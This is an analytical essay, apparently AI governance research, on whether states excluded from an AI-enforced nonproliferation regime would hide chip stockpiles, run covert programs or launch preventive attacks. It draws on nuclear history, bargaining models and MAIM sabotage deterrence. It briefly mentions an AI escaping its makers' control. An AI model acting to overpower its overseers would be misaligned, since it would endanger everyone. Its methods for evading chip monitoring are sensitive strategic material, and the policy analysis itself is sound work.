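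*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found attacks more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the government seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team got the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation, but other data might give a different result. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers.

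If AI enforcement followed this pattern, the founders would mostly attack states that were already their enemies, while a friendly state with a larger program might get only a warning. The finding about retaliation is weak evidence about Russia, since few of the states in the sample could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The study also explains when states attack but doesn't test whether the attacks work. We cannot judge that simply by comparing bombed programs with the rest, because attackers choose the programs that worry them most.

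Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the main effect of sanctions is invisible because they deter governments from ever starting a nuclear weapons program. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data on American sanctions. After Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start a program, so the governments that still tried were those that depended less on it. Sanctions have mostly failed to stop programs already under way.

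The visible record of sanctions can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 states would seek a forbidden weapon if nobody objected. The threat of sanctions deters 16 of them, and sanctions then persuade one of the other four to stop. An observer sees four programs and one success, a rate of 25 percent, although the policy stopped 17 of the 20 states. Now suppose that only five states ever wanted the weapon and the threat deterred one. If sanctions again persuade one of the other four to stop, the observer sees the same 25 percent rate, but the policy stopped only two of the five.

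Miller's argument relies on successes that can't be observed, so it needs a test. He tests it by asking whether dependent states changed their behavior after the threat became credible. The test is imperfect because many of those states also had American protection and so had less need of a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan, which he studies in detail, both gave up weapons work under pressure from the United States, which also defended them.

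His results, applied to AI, suggest that most excluded states would never start a covert program, since few could manage if they lost trade with both the United States and China. The regime's known violators would be a handful of isolated governments that sanctions could hardly hurt further. Their defiance would make enforcement look like a failure even if it had deterred everyone else. But deterring everyone else might not be enough for a regime meant to prevent superintelligence.

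### Stockpiling before a ban

Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips before a ban so that they keep some AI capability that nobody monitors. Most countries can legally buy chips today. Chips bought now would be insurance in case the founders cheat, fall out with each other, or use access to computing power to put pressure on everyone else.

A secret AI program would be inexpensive insurance. At the prices in the MIRI draft, a thousand H100 chips would cost about $31 million, less than a modern fighter jet. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would take two years to reach its upper training limit. A thousand chips working together as efficiently would take 12 days, and could match the training run behind DeepSeek-R1 in about a month and a half. Buildings, power and skilled staff would add to the cost, but many middle-income governments could afford it.

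Talk of a ban could therefore make the ban harder to enforce. The longer the founders negotiated in public, the more time other governments would have to buy chips, and each would have to consider that its rivals were buying them too. The founders would be under the same suspicion, since they own most of the chips. Barnett expects some states to refuse to declare chips in secret military data centers. Even a state that had hidden nothing would struggle to prove it to its rivals, and failure could be dangerous. Iraq was invaded in 2003 after it failed to convince the United States that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

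Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, build location checks into new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power through the cloud instead of owning it. These measures would work best if governments adopted them before anyone announced a ban. But a government that already feared exclusion would also see from them that its time to buy chips was running out.

### Is secret work a losing bet?

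The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects its proposed agreement to make an independent superintelligence program "a visible, difficult, losing bet". A state outside the agreement could not replace its aging chips. It would also struggle to hire researchers, because those who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest and the coalition would pay former AI developers to work on something safer.

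This is stronger than the nuclear version in one important respect, because Iran's missing uranium will still be usable decades from now, whereas a hidden stock of chips would soon begin to fail. But the value of the stock also depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose a third of the working chips fail every year. The table shows how much training the surviving chips could do after five years, measured by the quality of the model they could produce, with the starting level set to 1.

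| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Effective size of the stock after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.33 |
| 1.5 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 4.2 |
| 3 times | 32 |

The failure rate is invented, but the lowest estimate of recent progress that Barnett reports is a factor of 3 a year. At that pace of progress, a shrinking stock of chips becomes more dangerous every year. MIRI's plan depends on research restrictions slowing progress to well below its recent pace, even in countries that never agreed to them. The team concedes that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to do this.

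Copying is a problem that nuclear enforcers never had in this form. Soviet spies stole the design of the American bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. After a strike on a data center, the founders might be in the same position as the IAEA in Iran, where the buildings are in ruins and the most important material is unaccounted for. If the surviving model could do AI research, a state might use it to improve its methods without a large training run.

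The possible reward is also much greater. A bomb protects the government that has it, but a government might expect superintelligence to let it dominate everyone else. If it thinks success would help it nine times as much as punishment would hurt it, it would expect to gain on average from any attempt with more than a 10 percent chance of success. If the ratio is 99 to one, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The MIRI team recognizes the danger that a state will "dash for the finish line", and says that members with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted anyone could stop the project.

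A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would see nothing to gain from building it, so agreement about the danger would be a better deterrent than sanctions against a rush to build it. Barnett thinks agreement would be hardest to reach about systems that automate AI research, because they may look much less dangerous than the systems they could go on to build.

The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with states that defy such a ban. They are odd models. Sanctions hurt North Korea severely but did not stop it from building a bomb. The world has lived with that failure for twenty years because deterrence still works against a small nuclear arsenal. But according to MIRI, nobody would get a second chance after one failure with superintelligence.

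### Parity or a deterrent?

A covert program could aim for parity with the founders' best AI, or only for a deterrent, meaning enough capability to make attacking the state too harmful to the attacker. Parity would require training at or near the frontier, which takes many chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the few people who know how to do it. Chip denial and intelligence gathering should work best against a project of that size. The MIRI draft would also limit the founders' own AI, which would make parity easier to reach, but an outsider would still need thousands of chips to reach it quickly.

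A program meant only for deterrence might be much smaller than a frontier one. A state could run existing models on a small number of chips to protect its networks, repair damage faster or prepare retaliation against the founders' data centers. It would only need to be able to do enough harm that attacking it was not worthwhile. A regime could tolerate such a program more easily than a frontier one, since it need not bring anyone closer to superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, however, a state that crossed the training limits for defense would face the same penalties as one racing for dominance, so it would have less reason to stop at defense.

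Secrecy also works against deterrence, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot discourage an attack. The state would have to hide its program until it was ready and then reveal it, as North Korea did with its nuclear test in 2006. A nuclear explosion is immediately convincing, but the state would have as much trouble as the founders proving what its AI could do.

Layne's review gives reasons to doubt that a deterrent would satisfy a state. The Soviet Union kept building conventional forces after matching the American nuclear arsenal, and Russia opposed NATO expansion even though Russia could destroy any attacker. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though Israel had nuclear weapons, so a deterrent does not prevent every war. Before 1914, Germany built battleships partly because it wanted Britain to treat it as an equal. A large excluded state might want frontier AI for the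 same reason, and guaranteeing its safety would not remove that motive.

For a state that mainly fears attack, the best deterrent might be nuclear weapons rather than AI. The technology is eighty years old and needs no advanced chips, and its effect is not in doubt. A middle power that had lost a data center to the regime might decide that trying again with AI was hopeless and build a bomb instead. In stopping a covert AI program, the founders would have given a technically capable state a strong reason to start a covert nuclear one, which chip controls could not prevent.

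## Would an excluded state attack before the regime becomes too strong?

An excluded state with no allies and little hope of hiding an AI program could still attack while the regime was weak. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a later, unfavorable shift in power, rather than a preemptive one, which answers an assault the attacker believes is imminent. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI industry to prevent such a shift, so the evidence comes from models of bargaining, studies of a possible AI race between the United States and China, and the early nuclear age. This evidence suggests that weak outsiders would gain too little from open war and nuclear-armed ones would risk too much. Limited attacks and attacks based on a mistake are more likely.

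### The alternatives to attacking

A government that expects a rival to deploy much stronger AI within a couple of years has three broad options: accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement before it happens, or threaten sanctions, sabotage or force.

Acquiescence avoids a war but leaves the rival free to deploy unsafe AI or use it to entrench its own values. Most poor and middle-income countries would probably choose it because they could do little else. Great powers dislike giving way on matters of security or status, but they have sometimes done so. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power in the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war.

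An agreement would have to settle how safe the AI must be before anyone deploys it, and what its owner may use it for. Governments could probably agree on medicine and clean energy. They would find it harder to agree on physics research, which might lead to new weapons, and on preventing global catastrophes, which could mean surveillance and interference abroad. An AI-enforced regime would exist to prevent such catastrophes, so its founders would be asking outsiders to accept one of the most contentious uses first.

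A state can threaten a rival without anyone's consent, but threats can escalate from sanctions to espionage and sabotage, and then to air strikes. The early steps usually only delay a determined rival, which puts pressure on the state to take the next one. Financial and technology sanctions are mainly available to the United States and its allies, so an outsider such as Russia would have to start with the more dangerous steps.

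### Why the founders' promises might not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so rational governments should usually prefer a deal. Delaney illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* If the stronger country has an 80 percent chance of winning, the weaker can hand over about 80 percent of what is at stake, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

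The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that deals to avoid war fail for two main reasons. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. There may also be a commitment problem, where one side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. Robert Powell generalized the second reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that peace breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the declining state would lose more by waiting than its opponent can offer it now.

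Delaney thinks superintelligence would make this problem unusually severe, because a country that could overpower all the others would not have to fear a penalty for cheating. Delaney puts the chance that a sole developer would gain such an advantage above 50 percent. A commenter who had studied the question put it below 10 percent, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, and expected most governments to be just as skeptical. Governments that skeptical would be less likely to go to war to stop superintelligence, even if they were wrong.

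To see when an outsider would attack, suppose the benefits in dispute between it and the regime are worth 1 in each period, and both sides value each period at 0.9 times the one before. The whole future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The outsider wins with probability *p*₁ if it fights now and *p*₂ if it waits one period, and fighting reduces its total by *c*.

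War now is therefore worth 10*p*₁ − *c* to the outsider. If it waits, the regime can give it at most this period's benefits, which are worth 1. Once power has shifted, the regime has no reason to offer more than the outsider could get by fighting at its new odds, and offers nothing if fighting would not be worthwhile. The outsider attacks if

10*p*₁ − *c* > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10*p*₂ − *c*)

| Chance of winning now | Chance after one period | The outsider attacks if the cost is below |
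|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | It never attacks |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | It never attacks |

The weakest states have the least reason to attack the regime, even though they have the most to fear from it. Suppose winning a war is worth 10. An outsider with a 10 percent chance of winning could expect to gain at most 1, even if the war did it no damage, and the regime can offer it that much. A stronger outsider has more to lose by waiting. If its chance is about to fall from 40 to 10 percent and war would do it damage worth 2, fighting is worth 2 and waiting is worth only 1. The regime would give it more, but it cannot hand over the benefits of later periods in advance, and the outsider has no reason to trust a promise to hand them over later.

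Speed also matters, and the dangerous case is a fast rise that the outsider sees coming. A slow rise gives the founders time to compensate the outsider. If the same outsider's chance fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in six equal steps, the regime could keep the peace by giving up 65 percent of the first period's benefits and less in each later period. A sudden jump that the outsider doesn't foresee gives it no time to attack. This is consistent with the security curve, on which a state is safer if it jumps quickly past the range where it alarms others.

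Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more damaging. Even certain victory is worth only 10, so no outsider in this model attacks if war would do it 9 or more in damage. A nuclear war would do far more than that, which should restrain Russia, or China under a bloc regime, even though they are the strongest outsiders. But the model assumes that the value of living under the regime is never below 0. Without that assumption, an outsider with a 40 percent chance of winning would accept damage of 9 and attack if it valued its later life under the regime at less than about −6.7. A government might value it that low if it expected the founders to disarm the country and then destroy it.

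### When outsiders cannot see what the founders are building

The example assumes that the outsider knows how quickly its position will worsen. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study what happens when it has to guess. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. If a rival can observe these decisions perfectly, peace prevails, because a state that knows its arming would provoke a preventive war decides not to arm, as Monteiro explains in an earlier summary.

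Hidden arming removes this restraint. A state may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who expect this may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. An effective threat deters most states from arming, so most of those still under suspicion are innocent. They apply the argument to the Iraq War, in which the United States attacked Iraq over a weapons program that no longer existed.

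An excluded state might deter the regime's founders by threatening to attack early. For example, if Russia could see the founders building a system to track its submarines, and could credibly threaten to attack the system before it was ready, the founders might not build it. But they could develop much of the system as software inside ordinary data centers, where Russia would struggle to see it.

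Uncertainty can lead to war even when the founders have nothing to hide. The outsider with a 40 percent chance of winning might suspect a secret project that would cut its chance to 10 percent, though without such a project its chance would stay at 40 percent. If war means a loss of 2 for the outsider, it attacks when it thinks the project is more than about 44 percent likely. If the loss is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 24 percent, and an outsider that attacked at that point would be wrong about three times out of four. An outsider therefore needs less evidence to attack when it can use methods that bring it smaller losses, such as cyber sabotage.

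Openness would help if the founders had nothing to hide, but Delaney warns that a country that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND, includes a similar disagreement. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. A regime would do better to open its enforcement systems to outside inspection before they worked well enough to frighten anyone.

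An excluded state can also learn about the founders' intentions without attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment short of war. If the declining state trusted the rising one completely, a hostile rising state could gain a lot by pretending to be friendly. Containment reduces that gain, which makes real cooperation believable enough in the model to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large. An excluded state might therefore keep its own chips and cyber defenses while it watched how the regime behaved. In this model, rational preventive war happens only when the rising state's goals are known to conflict with the declining state's. That is more likely under a bloc regime set up to keep China behind than under a joint regime whose aims are still in doubt.

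### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the question most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine whether states would go to war over AGI, either to keep it for themselves or to deny it to a rival. They do not consider an international regime, so applying their framework to excluded states requires some inference. Clark (2025) lists the framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*.

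The first is the expected shift in power. Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If the technology spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind still has time to catch up. An AI-enforced regime would deliberately take much of that time away from outsiders. But a regime that also limited its founders' AI might produce no explosive growth or new weapons to fear.

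The second variable is whether an attack would work. Destroying one large data center would not be enough, because the founders could move the work to another. The chip factories in Taiwan are a more concentrated target, and China is close enough to reach them. Losing the factories would reduce the founders' supply of new chips for years, but the founders would still have all the chips they already had. An attack would probably work best early, before the founders had stockpiled spare hardware and dispersed their systems.

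The third factor is the risk of retaliation. An open missile strike on the United States would provoke a devastating response, whereas a cyberattack might provoke little response if nobody could prove who was responsible. The methods that are safest for an excluded state are therefore also the least likely to do lasting damage.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict seems. A government that expects to fight anyway, or expects a stronger rival to make unbearable demands, loses less by fighting now. Because the MIRI draft lets any member attack without prior approval, a state that wanted frontier AI would see conflict as more likely. A state with no interest in frontier AI could reasonably expect the regime to leave it alone.

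Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI has something definite to protect and better means of protecting it. If the finding also holds for an international regime, its founders would be more likely to start a war than the states they excluded.

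Clark thinks the result depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, and he warns that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is consistent with his concern. Participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI, and those who thought the first developer would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

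The trap is less complete for a regime that aims to prevent superintelligence, because a government's reason to attack depends on what it thinks superintelligence would do. A government that thinks it would give its owner control of the world has a reason to attack whoever seems close to it, but one that thinks it would kill everyone, including its owner, has no reason to attack founders who are sincerely preventing it. Advocates of such a regime therefore risk giving governments a reason to attack if they convey only how powerful the technology is.

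### What declining states have done

Truman did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. A few people urged the United States to use its advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

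The bargaining model seems at first to explain this case poorly. A state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 should attack unless war would cause it losses worth at least 7 of the 10 units at stake. American leaders had reasons to expect heavy losses. The United States had only about ten atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did, and many of them considered an unprovoked attack wrong. The model does not include this moral objection, which may have mattered a great deal.

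Here the stronger side, the United States, held back, so the case is better evidence of how founders might treat a rival than of how excluded states would behave. The Soviet Union, the outsider, didn't attack either. It faced a growing American arsenal but had a good reason to wait, because it expected to have its own bomb before long. An AI-enforced regime would try to remove that reason by keeping excluded states from catching up.

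The United States held back again in the 1960s. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow asked Nikita Khrushchev about jointly stopping China's nuclear program. Khrushchev disliked the program too, but showed no interest in acting. The next year President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The two strongest states could not agree to stop a weaker one, which is encouraging for Russia, though a joint regime would have settled in advance whether to act.

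Several Japanese leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war against the United States, but they attacked in December 1941 because they thought their chances would only get worse. The United States had frozen Japan's assets in July, which in practice cut off most of its oil. Japanese leaders expected their stocks to run out in about two years, and they knew that American shipyards were building a fleet they could not match.

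An excluded state that lost its supply of chips would be in less immediate trouble than Japan was. Its existing computers would go on working for years, whereas warships stop without fuel. Japan could also hope to capture and use oil fields in Southeast Asia. Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, so China could not capture and use them, only deny them to the bloc. The comparison would be closer if the regime combined chip denial with sanctions on food, fuel or finance.

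### Does the case for racing also justify attacking?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that whoever has superintelligence will dominate everyone else, which some people give as the reason the United States must build it first. The paper argues that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and rivals know this, they will see an American project as a threat to their existence and may attack it before it succeeds. Losing control of the AI would also be more dangerous, since an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers. Even if they kept control, whoever ran it would have enough power at home to overturn a democracy.

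Katzke and Futerman say the danger of war might not arise if rivals didn't understand how important superintelligence was, if the project stayed secret, or if rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the premise, and they think a project of the required scale probably couldn't be kept secret. The third could apply to China in an open race, but not under a regime that stopped outsiders from catching up.

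An excluded state might attack without intending a full-scale war. It might use cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories, and hope to keep the fighting limited. The bargaining model treats this as less harm from fighting. Suppose a limited attack would do the excluded state 1 unit of harm, but might escalate into a war that would do a further 50. If its chance of winning was about to fall from 40 percent to 10 percent, it would attack if it thought the chance of escalation was below 4 percent. Governments cannot estimate such small chances accurately, so the decision to attack could depend mostly on how optimistic a leader is.

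Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is sure the others will too. They conclude that states could avoid a race if they could verify each other's restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the outcome less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how strongly governments believe in those shared dangers.

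### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence by sabotage. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on MAIM. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing a data center. They think MAIM already describes the situation of great powers, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to defend.

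Under MAIM, as under an AI-enforced regime, states use force to stop dangerous projects. But MAIM exempts no state, so an outsider could threaten the regime's founders just as they threatened it. China could use the strategy against a bloc regime that tried to build superintelligence while denying it to others. Most excluded states could not, because they lack the intelligence agencies and weapons to damage American or Chinese data centers.

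Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates and extends the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could be confident enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that finished first could prevent the attack, so MAIM might even encourage racing. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could start a war.

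The lack of a threshold is the most damaging of these objections. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American progress closely because American projects will not be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. But it also points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent information about an American project and still not recognize when it became dangerous.

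Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers. They want states to use inspections to help distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI. They also want states to develop better cyber weapons, so that they could disable a project without bombing it, and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures reduce the danger of escalation more convincingly than they solve the problem of thresholds. For example, governments can agree to forbid AI systems from doing AI research without human supervision, but developers already give AI systems part of that work and will give them more each year.

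The MIRI draft's numerical limits on training are clearer than any of this, because a training run either exceeds 10^24 operations or it does not, although an outsider would need access to the data center to know. Clear limits would help excluded states avoid being attacked. They would be less help in judging when the founders' enforcement tools had become a threat, because no number of operations marks that point.

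Mazarr also thinks the underlying fear is exaggerated. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country control over the rest. A gradual shift is much easier to get through without war, as the six-step version of the bargaining example shows. But he accepts that even if he is right, leaders might believe a sudden shift is coming and act on that belief.

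### Would nuclear weapons protect an outsider?

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It should protect Russia, or China under a bloc regime, from invasion or an attempt to destroy its government, because no plausible gain would be worth losing several cities. It protects data centers much less well, because a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war over a ruined training run is hard to believe. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The founders might conclude that they could sabotage Russian AI projects without much risk.

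The founders would take a greater risk if their tools also threatened Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks on sites needed for its nuclear response among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also think stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to each other. An intrusion into a military network could alarm Moscow or Beijing even if the founders were only looking for hidden chips, because the victim may not be able to tell what the intruder wanted.

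Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost the entire arsenal at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and the results were independent, it would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time.

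AI might undermine the independence assumption, because one flaw in a command system could stop every launcher from receiving its orders. The attacker would then not need to destroy the launchers one by one. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable launchers this way, because states can isolate their nuclear command systems very thoroughly. Delaney also expects stranger methods, such as tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, to miss some weapons. A few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to deter most attackers.

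A government may act before it knows who is right. Karl Mueller stresses in the same RAND collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and Brundage warns that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. It would probably first try to make its weapons harder to destroy, for example by sending more submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their bases. If it still felt unsafe, it might plan to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, let field commanders fire without orders from the capital, or rely more on automatic systems.

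Dispersal is fairly safe, though a rival may mistake it for preparation for war. Quicker launch procedures are much more dangerous because they leave less time to notice an error. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A country that had shortened its procedures out of fear of AI might not leave such a decision to a skeptical officer. An excluded state that had not decided to attack could therefore start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

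A deliberate first strike would make sense only for a government that was nearly certain it would lose its deterrent and thought that loss would be as bad as nuclear war. Even then, attacking the founders' cities would guarantee its own destruction as long as their forces survived. It would more likely attack the specific system it feared, such as a data center, a satellite network or undersea sensors.

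The founders could make this less likely by staying away from nuclear forces. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a joint statement to reduce the incentives for a first strike and to favor weapons that could survive one. A regime could make a similar promise to Russia and let Russian experts check that its search tools did not cover submarine patrol areas or missile bases. But a government could then hide an AI cluster at a missile base.

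### Making attacks less useful

RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the danger without threatening sabotage. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects: protecting the targets so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the potential attacker a better alternative. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

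In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based mainly on protection. Drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win or slow the race. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, adds public commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when both sides were safer because neither could disarm the other.

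Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that nobody can stop a country's AI development by destroying a few sites. If the founders followed this advice, an excluded state would have much less to gain from a preventive attack. The excluded state could also follow parts of it, by protecting its own power grid, networks and nuclear forces.

But a regime cannot let everyone become resilient, because it must be able to find and disable forbidden data centers, and hardened, scattered sites would be the hardest to stop. Plan A deliberately makes its founders' new data centers vulnerable by fitting them with kill switches or placing them where a rival could destroy them. This reassures each founder about the other, but it also gives an excluded state better targets. The founders could reduce the risk by defending the sites against outsiders while leaving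 each other's switches in place, though an outsider may still try to take control of the switches.
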